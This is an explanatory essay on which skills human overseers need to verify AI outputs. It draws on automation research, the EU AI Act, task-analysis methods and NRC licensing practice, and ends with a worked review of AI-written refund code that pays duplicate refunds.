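# The skills human overseers must retain to verify AI outputs

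## What a system design assumes about the person who checks its output

In human oversight of AI, people called overseers check an AI system's outputs and reject, correct or escalate them when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use. Whether oversight works depends partly on the overseers' skills. Research on those skills is older than today's AI. Much of it comes from studies of aircraft and chemical plants, and newer work also covers medicine, law and software.

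*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its framework for oversight with a tool that examines CT scans of the head for fresh bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions of each scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. If a hospital using the tool has the policy "a radiologist reviews every output," whoever wrote it is assuming a lot about the radiologist.

- She sees the scan itself, as well as the tool's score, and has enough minutes to read it.
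- She can find a bleed in a region that the tool left unmarked, and can recognise a harmless calcification that the tool marked as blood.
- She knows which kinds of scan the tool handles badly.
- She forms her own view even when the score is very low and the last two hundred low scores were right.
- She is still paying attention at the fortieth scan of the shift.
- She has the authority to change the report, and will use it when that means an argument with a colleague.

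Only some of these assumptions are about skill. The rest concern time, information, attention and authority, and the hospital can get any of them wrong even if its radiologist is excellent. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), warns that adding human oversight to an automated system can lead both the organisation using it and the people it affects to wrongly assume that the system will always perform reliably.

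### Checking, doing and the two error rates

Verification skill is the ability to judge whether an output in a specified task is correct and fit for its use. Execution skill is the ability to produce the output oneself, which in radiology means reading an unmarked scan and writing the report. The two skills overlap heavily in radiology, since checking a scan properly is much like reading it. In other fields, a person can sometimes verify an output without being able to produce it. For example, a lawyer who speaks no Japanese may still notice that a translated contract has lost a clause.

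A count of caught errors is a poor measure of verification skill. Suppose the tool drafts 100 reports, 10 of them faulty. A reviewer who rejects all 100 catches every error but is useless, because the hospital must redo 90 sound reports. Any fair score must therefore include both the hit rate (the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags).

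| Reviewer | Faulty reports flagged (of 10) | Sound reports flagged (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Careful | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% |
| Stricter | 9 | 18 | 90% | 20% |

If 10 of 100 reports are faulty, a reviewer who accepts them all is right about 90 but catches no faults, so overall accuracy is misleading. If a reviewer flags faulty and sound reports at the same rate, the flags don't help identify which reports are faulty.

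Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell faulty reports from sound ones and their readiness to flag a report. In its simplest form, the measure of ability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The careful reviewer scores 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and the stricter reviewer scores 1.28 − (−0.84), which is also 2.12. The stricter reviewer catches one more error but also rejects nine more sound reports, and is no better at telling the two apart. A hospital may well prefer the stricter reviewer because a missed bleed can seriously harm a patient, but it would be choosing a different threshold for flagging reports rather than greater skill.

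### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how overseers lose their skill, comes from process control. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators' remaining job is to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

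Taking over control requires abilities that monitoring does not exercise. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether an odd response from the plant comes from a fault or his own misjudgment. People recall knowledge best when they use it often, and operators develop the understanding they need to improvise in unusual situations only through use and feedback, which classroom teaching alone cannot provide. By the time an operator has to take over and use these abilities, something has usually already gone wrong.

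Bainbridge also worried that automated plants rely on the skills of their first monitors, who are former manual operators, and that their successors never have the chance to acquire those skills. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

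The argument is brief, and its evidence comes mostly from industrial plants. Part of it concerns the timing of control movements, which matters little to someone checking a contract. The part about knowledge applies more easily, but whether a checker keeps practising can depend on how she uses the tool, a complication the plant operator did not face. A radiologist who reads each scan before looking at the tool's marks is still practising her trade, unlike one who only glances at the marks. Radiologists at two hospitals with the same policy could therefore end up with very different levels of skill. Only measurement can show how fast skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, sets in.

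### Why a reviewer misses an error

If the radiologist approves a report that missed a bleed because she cannot recognise bleeds of that kind, sending her on a course is the right response. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, recommend training that confronts people with a system's actual errors, and note that doctors with more expertise in a disease can more easily tell when a system has misdiagnosed it.

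But the radiologist may have been able to see the bleed and deferred to the machine anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice and to miss what the system fails to flag. Sterz and colleagues point out that it becomes more likely when a system performs well, because people have good reason to turn their attention to other work and grow careless after a run without bad consequences. More anatomy training will not fix this, but having the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the tool's answer might. Forcing people to think about a case before they decide seems to reduce the bias somewhat, although they like the system less for it. Making reviewers answer for their decisions can also sharpen attention, but if every override means filing a report, some reviewers will stop overriding.

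The person checking the output may also lack situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening in the system she oversees. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no such preparation. For a single scan, the missing context may be only the patient's history and an earlier image. The problem is bigger when an AI agent works for hours through many steps and then hands a half-finished job to an engineer. The remedies are time, good records and displays that show how the present state came about. Bainbridge held that when a failure unfolds in seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

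The hospital can tell these cases apart by showing the radiologist the same scan without the tool's marks and giving her plenty of time. If she finds the bleed at once, she most likely deferred to the tool or rushed on the first reading. If she finds it only after seeing the patient's history, she lacked context the first time. If she misses it even with the history, she lacks the skill.

### The role sets the skill

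The skills an overseer needs also depend on what the organisation wants from oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, error detection and synergy, which they describe as increasingly demanding. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means stepping in on wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone, well enough that the person and the system together outperform either alone.

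That order ranks the results, not the execution skill each requires. Handover probably requires the most, because somebody has to read the scans unaided when the CT tool goes down. Error detection may require less, at least where the overseer can halt the process or refer a doubtful case to someone else. Synergy also requires a very low false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who overrides correct outputs brings the joint performance below that of the tool. A policy that mentions only "review" doesn't specify which of these the hospital expects.

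The skill needed also depends on the overseer's place in the organisation. In the hospital example, a senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. The safety officer needs to read trends in aggregate data and could do the job well without knowing how to find a small bleed.

Skill is in any case only one ingredient. Sterz and colleagues take the reduction of risk as the aim of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

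- causal power: the overseer can actually change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. Being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so it makes the conditions easier to meet but is not a further condition. Domain expertise mainly helps with epistemic access and sometimes with causal power, whereas training can in principle help with all four conditions. The scheme explains why a brilliant radiologist with a broken override button is not an effective overseer. However, the definition requires "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues treat how much is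 enough in a given context as outside the scope of their paper. Answering that question requires examining the work itself, which is the purpose of task analysis, a family of methods for deriving what a worker must know from the goals, steps and decisions of the job.

### What the AI Act asks for

European law has the same gap. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

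- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

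Neither article defines competence. Article 26 requires a hospital's radiologist to be competent, but it doesn't specify whether she must be able to read scans unaided or how many of the tool's errors she should catch. Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14 uneven, because a stop button is a concrete requirement while understanding a system's limitations is a vague one. They also note that the list omits understanding the system's input, which an overseer may need just as much. Technical standards could fill in some of the detail, but in 2024 that work had barely begun, and courts would still have to judge whether a given arrangement was effective. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a 2025 seminar report edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists the conditions under which oversight counts as sufficiently effective as an open question.

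Organisations have some extra time to find out, because an amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The CT tool would presumably fall under the later date.

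### Four answers in competition

Checkers may need nearly all the skill required to do the task themselves. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposal for managing teams that work with AI, describes a "validation paradox" in which organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, yet checking the output requires those same people's skills because its errors are written in fluent, confident prose. The paradox is part of a conceptual framework, and Bara has not tested it in the field. If Bara is right, people who cannot do a task will miss faults that practitioners catch, even when they have ample time and no machine verdict to rely on.

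A narrower verification skill might be enough instead. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people should move from producing work towards specifying, verifying and overseeing it, though they concede that labour-market data barely show such a shift so far. Their argument would be easiest to act on if people could learn to verify without first learning to produce. Bainbridge reported older findings that simple pictures were adequate for training operators to detect some faults, provided that the fault was visible in the steady state of the control panel, but that training in recognition did not prepare them for unknown faults. Whether a narrower skill is enough therefore depends largely on how many AI errors are of kinds that a checker can learn in advance.

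Tools and further AI assistance could also replace much of the domain skill. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. The system passes the case to a person only if the set holds more than one answer. On certain tasks, restricting the person's choice to that set raised accuracy. The standing objection is Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm system is not working. Gaube and colleagues add that explanations and transparency do not guarantee that an overseer understands the system or intervenes reliably.

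Finally, some oversight roles may require what people cannot do. Bainbridge held that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because human judgment was not good enough for the decision, since the monitor has no firm ground for rejecting the computer's answer. Critics of oversight mandates want evidence that people can supervise a system before the law relies on them to do it. Sterz and colleagues, who summarise this criticism, reply that operators have caught automated errors in some real settings, and they resist dismissing oversight wholesale. The claim of impossibility needs testing for each role. One good demonstration that overseers catch the errors refutes it for that role, but a poor result leaves it undecided until researchers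 have ruled out haste, deference and missing context as causes.

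## How task analysis derives the skills a role requires

Task analysis works down from what a system has to achieve to what a particular person has to know. In an invented example, a chemical plant cools a reactor with water from a tank, and a controller opens a valve to refill the tank when its level drops. If the level keeps dropping past a certain mark, an alarm sounds in the control room. The operator then has about twenty minutes to find out what is wrong and keep the reactor cool before the tank runs dry. The plant's owner wants to know what skills the operator needs.

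### From a function to a skill

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) describes a complete method for deriving skills from functions, for companies that want to build or run nuclear plants. Designers start with the plant's goals and the functions that serve them, then allocate each function to people, machines or both. They break the people's share into tasks, work out what each task requires and group the tasks into jobs.

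The NRC favours automation for actions that must happen within seconds, repeat many times or need very precise control. It favours people for functions that depend on knowledge and judgment. Designers may also give people a function to keep them familiar with the process in case they have to take over. In the example, the controller refills the tank because that job is routine, and a machine shuts the reactor down if it overheats because nobody could react fast enough. The operator works out why the tank level is falling because the causes vary too much for a fixed rule.

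Some arrangements lie between manual and automatic control, and they require different skills. Under operation by consent, the automation takes over a function when the operator directs it to, so they must judge whether the moment is right. Under operation by exception, the automation runs on its own except in predefined situations, which the operator must recognise.

The NRC expects designers to count the two tasks Bainbridge described, monitoring the automation and taking over from it, among the operator's responsibilities. For example, if an automatic controller refills the tank, the operator still has to notice when it fails to. Designers must also consider all of an operator's functions together, because each may be reasonable by itself while the total is too much for one person when four alarms are sounding.

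In the tank example, the operator needs readings of the level, the flow into the tank and the flow out to find the cause. To decide whether the tank is really losing water, she must know how the three readings should fit together. The plant can hire people who already know this or teach it, and it can test for it by showing candidates a set of readings and asking what is happening. Mistakes made early in the analysis carry through to the end. If the designers forget that the level sensor can fail, nobody will list the decision about whether the loss is real, train people for it or test them on it.

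### Hierarchical task analysis

Researchers at the University of Hull developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s. Its original purpose, according to Stanton's *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006), was to determine training requirements. Industry's existing time-and-motion methods suited repetitive manual work but were little help with process operators, who mostly watched and thought.

In AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a short guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the analyst begins by defining the task and the purpose of the analysis. She then collects data on the technology, the decisions, the constraints and the way team members and machines interact. The analysis itself is a loop, which Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty (2013), in *Human Factors Methods*, draw as a flowchart:

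1. State the overall goal.
2. List the subordinate operations that achieve it.
3. Write a plan that gives the order of the operations and the conditions for doing them.
4. Check whether the operations and the plan describe the goal adequately, and revise them if they don't.
5. Take each operation in turn and decide whether to break it down further. If so, treat it as a goal and go back to step 2.
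6. Stop when no operation needs further breakdown.

For the tank alarm, the result might look like this:

- **0. Keep the reactor cool after a low-level alarm**
  - 1. Find out why the level reads low
    - 1.1 Check the trend of the level reading
    - 1.2 Compare the flow into the tank with the flow out
    - 1.3 Ask a field operator to read the sight glass, a tube on the tank that shows the actual level
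  - 2. Restore the water supply
    - 2.1 Open the refill valve by hand
    - 2.2 Switch to the reserve tank
  - 3. Shut down the reactor
- **Plan 0:** Do 1. If the tank is losing water, do 2. If the supply is not back within five minutes, do 3.
- **Plan 1:** Do 1.1 and 1.2. If more water is entering than leaving but the reading still falls, do 1.3.

The plans specify when to do each operation, while the numbers are only labels. Much of the skill lies in recognising when a plan's conditions are met. Under Plan 1, the operator calls for the sight glass only when the readings conflict, so she must be able to tell when they do. Suppose 2 cubic metres of water flow in each minute and 1.5 flow out. The tank should gain half a cubic metre a minute. If the reading falls instead, either water is escaping somewhere else or the sensor is wrong.

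The method's inventors thought of each goal as a control loop, like a thermostat. The operator compares the present state with the desired one, acts, and compares again until the two match. Every goal in the hierarchy therefore requires the skill of checking whether it has been achieved. To finish operation 2, for example, the operator must switch to the reserve tank and confirm that its water is reaching the reactor.

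An analyst could keep splitting operations into smaller ones, down to individual finger movements. The usual rule for deciding when to stop multiplies the probability of inadequate performance, P, by its cost, C. According to the Usability Body of Knowledge, an online reference for designers, the product helps estimate whether further analysis is worth the effort. For example, if a failure to keep the reactor cool costs the plant $200,000, and the plant tolerates an expected loss of $500 per alarm for any one operation, the analyst can stop splitting an operation once its probability of causing that failure is at most 1 in 400 per alarm.

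| Operation | P | C | P × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Switch to the reserve tank | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 | Stop |
| 1. Find out why the level reads low | 1 in 20 | $200,000 | $10,000 | Break down |
| 1.1 Check the trend | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 | Stop |
| 1.2 Compare the flows | 1 in 25 | $200,000 | $8,000 | Break down |

The rule directs the analyst's effort to the flow comparison, where the operator is most likely to make an expensive mistake. However, the result is only as accurate as the two estimates used to calculate it. P depends on who is doing the job, so a breakdown detailed enough for a veteran may stop too early for a trainee. If an alarm sounds only once in ten years, the plant will have hardly any failures to count, and someone will have to guess P.

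Hierarchical analysis describes tasks that already exist, and the Usability Body of Knowledge warns against using it to predict new ones. The phrase "compare the flows" also leaves out how a good operator compares them. An analyst who only watches people work or reads the manual may well record the steps a beginner follows and miss what makes an experienced operator suspicious of a reading.

### Cognitive task analysis

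Cognitive task analysis is meant to find those hidden judgments. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, traces the term to the late 1970s, when machines were taking over physical and repetitive work and leaving people with tasks that required more thought. She cites a review that classified more than 100 methods. Most of the widely used ones depend on interviews with experts, but experts can't easily explain what they do. If the plant asks a veteran how she handles low-level alarms, she may say that she looks at the readings and decides.

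The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed, avoids this problem by asking about one real incident. Experts often remember unusual or difficult cases in detail, including things that a general description leaves out. The interview takes about two hours. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020), a guide that the research organisation MITRE produced for a US defence project, divides it into four passes through the same story, called sweeps. An interview with a veteran of the tank alarm might proceed as follows.

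- **Choosing the incident.** "Tell me about a low-level alarm that really tested you." The veteran gives a short account from beginning to end.
- **Building the timeline.** "When did you stop believing the gauge?" Together they mark each point at which her understanding changed, or at which she made a decision or took an important action.
- **Deepening.** "What did you see just before you called the field operator? What were you most worried about?" The interviewer asks about cues, sources of information and priorities at each point on the timeline.
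- **What if.** "What would you have done if nobody had answered the radio?" The answers bring out options that she considered and rejected, and show how far her choice depended on the circumstances.

The method needs a skilled interviewer. Militello reports that beginners struggled to draw out a suitable incident and often started asking detailed questions before they had a timeline, which left them with a jumbled account. The US Navy wanted a method that its instructors could use without training in psychology. Militello led the project that produced applied cognitive task analysis, or ACTA, which she and Robert Hutton published in 1998. It consists of three interviews, which analysts can use separately or together.

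In the task diagram interview, the expert breaks a job into three to six steps and says which of them require difficult thinking. For the tank alarm, she would probably circle "find out why the level reads low". The knowledge audit then collects short examples of expertise in that step, so that the interviewer doesn't have to find one rich incident. Dominguez and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three or four experts, for one to two hours each. The interviewer asks, for example:

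- Have you ever noticed that something was missing which should have happened by then?
- Has your experience ever stopped you from being fooled by the equipment?
- When did you foresee how a situation would develop while a beginner did not?
- If you watched a novice at work, how could you tell that he had lost the big picture?

For every example, the interviewer also asks why novices find it hard and which cues or strategies the expert uses, then records the answers in a table. The rows below are invented to fit the tank alarm. The last column is an addition to the standard form and lists a skill for each row that the plant could train or test.

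| Expert's example | Why novices find it hard | Cues and strategies | Skill to train or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refill valve opened but the level went on falling | They see the valve open and assume the problem is over | Compares the two flows, then waits a minute for the level to turn | Predict from the flows which way the level should move |
| The gauge drifted low while the tank was full | They believe the reading | Remembers that this sensor drifts in cold weather and asks for the sight glass | Recognise when a reading needs an independent check |
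| The tank was going to run dry before anyone found the leak | They keep looking for the cause | Works out the minutes left and sets a deadline for shutting down | Estimate the time left and stop diagnosing when it runs out |

The hierarchy had no operation for estimating the time left, only a five-minute limit in Plan 0. That limit works if the tank is draining at the usual speed but may be far too long if a pipe has burst. Interviews can correct a hierarchy in this way, by showing where the plan uses a fixed rule in place of a judgment that experts make.

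In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario, which can be as simple as a few pages of text, and lists the main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what she thinks is going on, what she would do, what information she based this on, how else she might read the situation and what errors an inexperienced person would make. The experts all work through the same scenario, rather than each describing a different incident as in a critical decision interview, so the analyst can see where they disagree. If two of five experts would shut the reactor down at once and three would wait for the sight glass, the plant needs to resolve that disagreement before it trains anyone.

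### Goal-directed task analysis

An operator who knows how to judge the tank's state still needs the right information to do it. Goal-directed task analysis identifies that information by listing her goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then the information each decision requires. Dominguez and colleagues phrase the decisions as questions and sort the information by Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next.

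One decision in the tank example is "Can I restore the supply before the tank runs dry?"

- **Perception:** the level, both flows and the position of the refill valve.
- **Comprehension:** whether the tank is losing water, and how fast.
- **Projection:** the minutes until the tank is empty, compared with the minutes needed to switch to the reserve tank.

The analyst lists this information without reference to any existing display or technology, because an analysis of current practice tends to record whatever the current screens show. If no screen shows the minutes left, the operator has to work them out in her head, so mental estimation is a required skill. Adding the figure to the display removes that requirement, at least while the display works and the sensor behind it is accurate. The required skills therefore always depend on the interface, and a software update can change them.

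A full goal-directed analysis covers all the goals in a field of work and takes about a month. Analysts can combine it with the other methods. In *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010) likewise found that these two methods give highly complementary results. Cognitive work analysis describes the constraints on work instead of its steps.

### What she must know and what the display shows

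Some failures look like a lack of skill even though no amount of skill would have prevented them. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use formal logic to identify these failures by comparing what an operator has to know with what she could possibly know from the interface.

The model has three parts: the operator, the machine and the environment. The operator's local state is all the information available to her at a given moment. Two situations look alike to her if her local state is the same in both. In the strict sense, she knows a fact φ only if φ is true in every situation that looks like the present one, which logicians write as Kφ. If a car's brake-fluid warning light may be broken, a driver who sees that it is off doesn't know that the fluid is sufficient, because a car with low fluid and a dead bulb would look the same to her.

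Real operators don't draw every conclusion that logic allows. Moses and Shamo therefore add a second, more limited kind of knowledge. It contains the facts on the display, some basic background knowledge, and the conclusions that follow from these by a small set of inferences in the operator's head, such as "if more flows in than out, the level should rise". Write Bφ when she concludes φ in this limited way. An operator's knowledge is satisfactory if it meets two conditions:

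- **Soundness:** whatever she concludes is true, so Bφ implies φ.
- **Adequacy:** whenever the system is in an unacceptable state, she concludes that it is. If *bad* stands for "the current state is unacceptable", then *bad* implies B(*bad*). Adequacy also requires soundness.

Moses and Shamo prove that in a sound system, believing φ (Bφ) implies knowing φ (Kφ). In practice, if a dangerous situation and a harmless one look exactly alike to an operator, she will draw the same conclusion in both. If she concludes that there is danger, she is wrong in the harmless case, and if she doesn't, she misses the dangerous one. Training can change which mistake she makes, but only a change in the information she receives can remove both.

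The tank has this problem. More water is entering than leaving, yet the level reading falls. A leak would produce those readings, but so could a drifting sensor on a full tank. An operator confined to the control room can't tell the two apart, however experienced she is. She could treat every such case as a leak, but then she would shut down the reactor for faulty sensors. A strict reviewer makes the same tradeoff between hits and false alarms. A second level sensor or a colleague at the sight glass would help.

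Moses and Shamo apply the model to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator went back and edited the treatment data so quickly that the machine never registered the change. Her screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready, just as it would have after a successful edit, but the machine delivered the dose according to the old values. No operator could have told from the screen that the edit had failed, so retraining would have been the wrong response. Moses and Shamo show that the operator's knowledge becomes satisfactory once the machine indicates whether it has processed the edited data.

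A design that passes this test may still fail in use, because the model assumes that the operator notices the display, reads it correctly and knows the necessary inferences. Moses and Shamo concede that most systems are much harder to model than the Therac-25. The test is most useful early on, for ruling out skills that nobody could exercise with the planned interface.

### A regulator that asks for the whole chain

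In most industries, an employer can write a job description without a task analysis. When a company applies for a US nuclear licence, however, NRC staff use a review model to examine twelve elements of its work on human factors, including function allocation, task analysis, training, validation and the monitoring of performance after the plant opens.

The applicant must select tasks from the full range of operating conditions, including emergencies. These must include monitoring automation that is important to safety and taking over when it fails. For each task, the applicant describes the alarms, information, decisions, actions and workload involved, as well as the number of people, time, knowledge and abilities required.

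For the human actions that matter most to safety, the applicant must compare the time available with the time required and justify a margin between them. In the tank example, suppose the operator needs one minute to respond to the alarm, three to compare the readings, six to get a sight-glass reading and four to switch tanks. She uses fourteen of her twenty minutes, which leaves a margin of six. If the only field operator is ten minutes away at the other end of the site, the tank operator runs out of time, however skilled she is at diagnosis. The NRC wants applicants to reduce bias in time estimates based on expert judgment and to assess the uncertainty in those estimates.

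The applicant then uses the listed knowledge and abilities to plan staffing and training. It derives learning objectives from the analysis, teaches to them, tests whether trainees have mastered them and revises the course based on how people perform on the job. Tests can be written or oral, or take place during walkthroughs, in a simulator or at work. Training must also prepare people for instruments and displays that fail, so in the tank example an operator with a "minutes left" display would still have to learn to estimate the figure herself.

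Finally, the applicant tests the complete system, including its people, in simulated events. The NRC warns against choosing too many scenarios that everyone expects to go well. Some scenarios must go beyond what the procedures fully cover. In the NRC's example, a steam generator tube ruptures when the radiation monitors that would normally detect it have failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes. The crew can treat the symptoms by following procedures, but may have to reason from their understanding of the plant to identify the rupture.

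Binding requirements come from statutes, regulations, licences and orders, not from the review model. The NRC offers the model's training criteria only as information, because its staff review training programmes under a separate plan, but federal regulations do require a systematic approach to training. The model provides for periodic retraining but sets no interval, and it does not address how quickly skills fade. Even so, an applicant who follows it has to show where each required skill comes from, whereas Article 26 of the AI Act only requires a deployer to assign someone competent.

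### How reliable the resulting list is

Two analysts who study the same job may produce different lists. Dominguez and colleagues recommend sending interviewers in pairs, because one may catch a vague statement that the other lets pass. When analysts sort interview excerpts into categories, two or three of them first sort the same 20 to 50 excerpts independently and discuss their differences. If they disagree often, they revise the categories and try again.

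Afterwards the analysts can measure their agreement with the kappa statistic, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of excerpts on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two analysts who agree on 40 of 50 excerpts, when chance would give 25, score (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Some projects skip the calculation and rely on practice and review. Kappa measures only whether analysts label the same words in the same way, so they can agree perfectly and still miss something no expert mentioned, such as the sensor drifting in cold weather.

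Omission is the harder problem, because experts use much of their knowledge without consciously recalling it, and interviews can recover only part of this tacit knowledge. Militello cites some reassuring studies of the critical decision method. In one, people described the same incident in the same way three and five months after the first interview, although a consistent story can still be incomplete or wrong. In other work, an independent group of nurses judged the findings from interviews with nurses to be accurate, useful and specific. Those interviews also revealed expertise missing from the existing training materials, which is good evidence that the method finds things a manual leaves out but doesn't show how much the interviews themselves missed.

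ACTA has been tested more formally. Militello recruited 23 graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis. Twelve interviewed firefighters and eleven interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and psychologists rated the material without knowing which group had produced it. After a six-hour workshop on the techniques, the students could elicit accurate and relevant information about how the experts thought, and turn it into training materials. This suggests that ordinary instructors could learn the method quickly. But the raters judged the material, not the performance of anyone who had trained with it, and the subject experts among them may share the blind spots of the experts interviewed.

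Militello also reports that training based on cognitive task analysis at a children's hospital improved both the recognition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patient outcomes. Evidence from performance counts most, but this programme also included realistic scenarios and practice in a simulation centre, so the improvement can't all be credited to a correct list of skills. Militello led ACTA's development and has spent her career on these methods, which is another reason to want independent tests.

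A list of required skills is a hypothesis until someone tests it. To test whether the job requires comparing flows, the plant's owner could teach that skill to a randomly chosen half of a group of trainees and give the other half the same hours of general instruction. Both halves would then face simulated leaks, stuck valves and drifting sensors, with a sight-glass reading available on request. If the trained half catches more real losses of water without more needless shutdowns, the skill matters and the course teaches it. If the halves perform alike, a short separate test of flow comparison would help explain why. If the trained half does well on that test, they have learned a skill that the job, at least as simulated, doesn't depend on. If they do badly, the course has failed to teach the skill and the hypothesis remains open.

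## A worked task analysis of reviewing AI-written code

Many software teams have a developer review AI-written code before releasing it. The following case and its analysis are invented to illustrate the skills this review requires.

An online shop uses a payment service to return money to its customers. At first the service could refund only whole orders, and its refund function worked in four stages:

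1. Check that the customer has paid for the order and has not yet had a refund.
2. Tell the bank to pay the customer.
3. Record the refund in the database.
4. Reply to the shop that the refund is complete.

The shop now wants to offer partial refunds, so that a customer who spent $100 can get $30 back for a broken mug. A developer has an AI system rewrite stage 1. The old function rejected any refund request on an order that already had a refund. The new one adds up all the refunds on the order, including the latest request, and rejects the request only if the total exceeds the amount paid. The AI system also writes five tests, all of which pass.

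| Test on a $100 order | Requests | Result the test counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | $100 | Customer receives $100 |
| Partial refund | $30 | Customer receives $30 |
| Two partial refunds | $30, then $30 | Customer receives $60 |
| Refund too large | $30, then $80 | Customer receives only the $30 |
| Second full refund | $100, then $100 | Customer receives only the first $100 |

The function still has a serious fault: it can pay the same refund more than once. Networks sometimes lose messages, so the shop's program resends a request if it gets no reply within ten seconds. Suppose the service pays the customer $30 and records the refund, but its reply is lost and the shop's program resends the request. The old function would have found a refund on the order and stopped. The new function adds $30 to the $30 already on record, finds that $60 is less than the $100 limit, and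 pays again. If the second reply were lost too, a third request would bring the total to $90, and only a fourth would exceed the limit.

The old check allowed only one refund per order and, as a side effect, blocked repeated requests. Nobody mentioned this when they described the new feature, and removing the old rule also removed the protection.

### The review in five steps

A hierarchical task analysis of the review might begin like this:

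- **0. Decide whether to release the change**
  - 1. Establish what the change should do
  - 2. List how it could be wrong
  - 3. Gather evidence
  - 4. Weigh the evidence
  - 5. Accept, reject or escalate
- **Plan 0:** Do 1 to 5 in order. If 3 or 4 reveals a new way to fail, go back to 2. If nobody at hand can settle 1, go straight to 5 and escalate.

The developer asked for partial refunds, but the reviewer also has to know the invariant, a rule that must always hold. Here, each refund the shop approves must reach the customer exactly once. This invariant is not in the request or the changed lines, and the ten-second rule is in the shop's program, which the reviewer may never open. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when relevant cues are hidden or scattered across systems.

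For the second step, Bara offers a checklist of seven points for AI-written code, including whether it follows the right business rules and whether it handles failures. Bara warns that such code may pass basic tests but fail on boundary values, missing values or simultaneous requests. The checklist would point the reviewer in the right direction, but she would still have to work out what a failure looks like in this function. She might think of three:

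- The reply gets lost after stage 3, and the shop resends the request.
- The service crashes between stages 2 and 3. The customer has the money but the database has no record of it, so the resent request looks like the first one. The old function had this fault as well.
- Two copies of the request arrive together, and both pass the check before either refund is on record.

To gather evidence on the lost reply, she can trace the program's state by following the recorded total from $0 before the first request to $30 after it and $60 after the second. She can also run a test, but it has to be a discriminating one, which a sound function passes and a faulty one fails. She has to repeat a partial refund. The faulty function would pass the more obvious test, requesting a full refund twice, because a second $100 would exceed the limit.

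The AI system's third test does repeat a request, but it counts $60 as correct because the test represents a customer with two broken mugs. The function receives the same two requests whether the customer broke two mugs or the network lost one reply. As with the tank operator, whose readings could not distinguish a leak from a drifting sensor, the remedy is more information. The shop can give each refund a number and reuse that number whenever it resends the request, so that the service can avoid paying the same refund twice.

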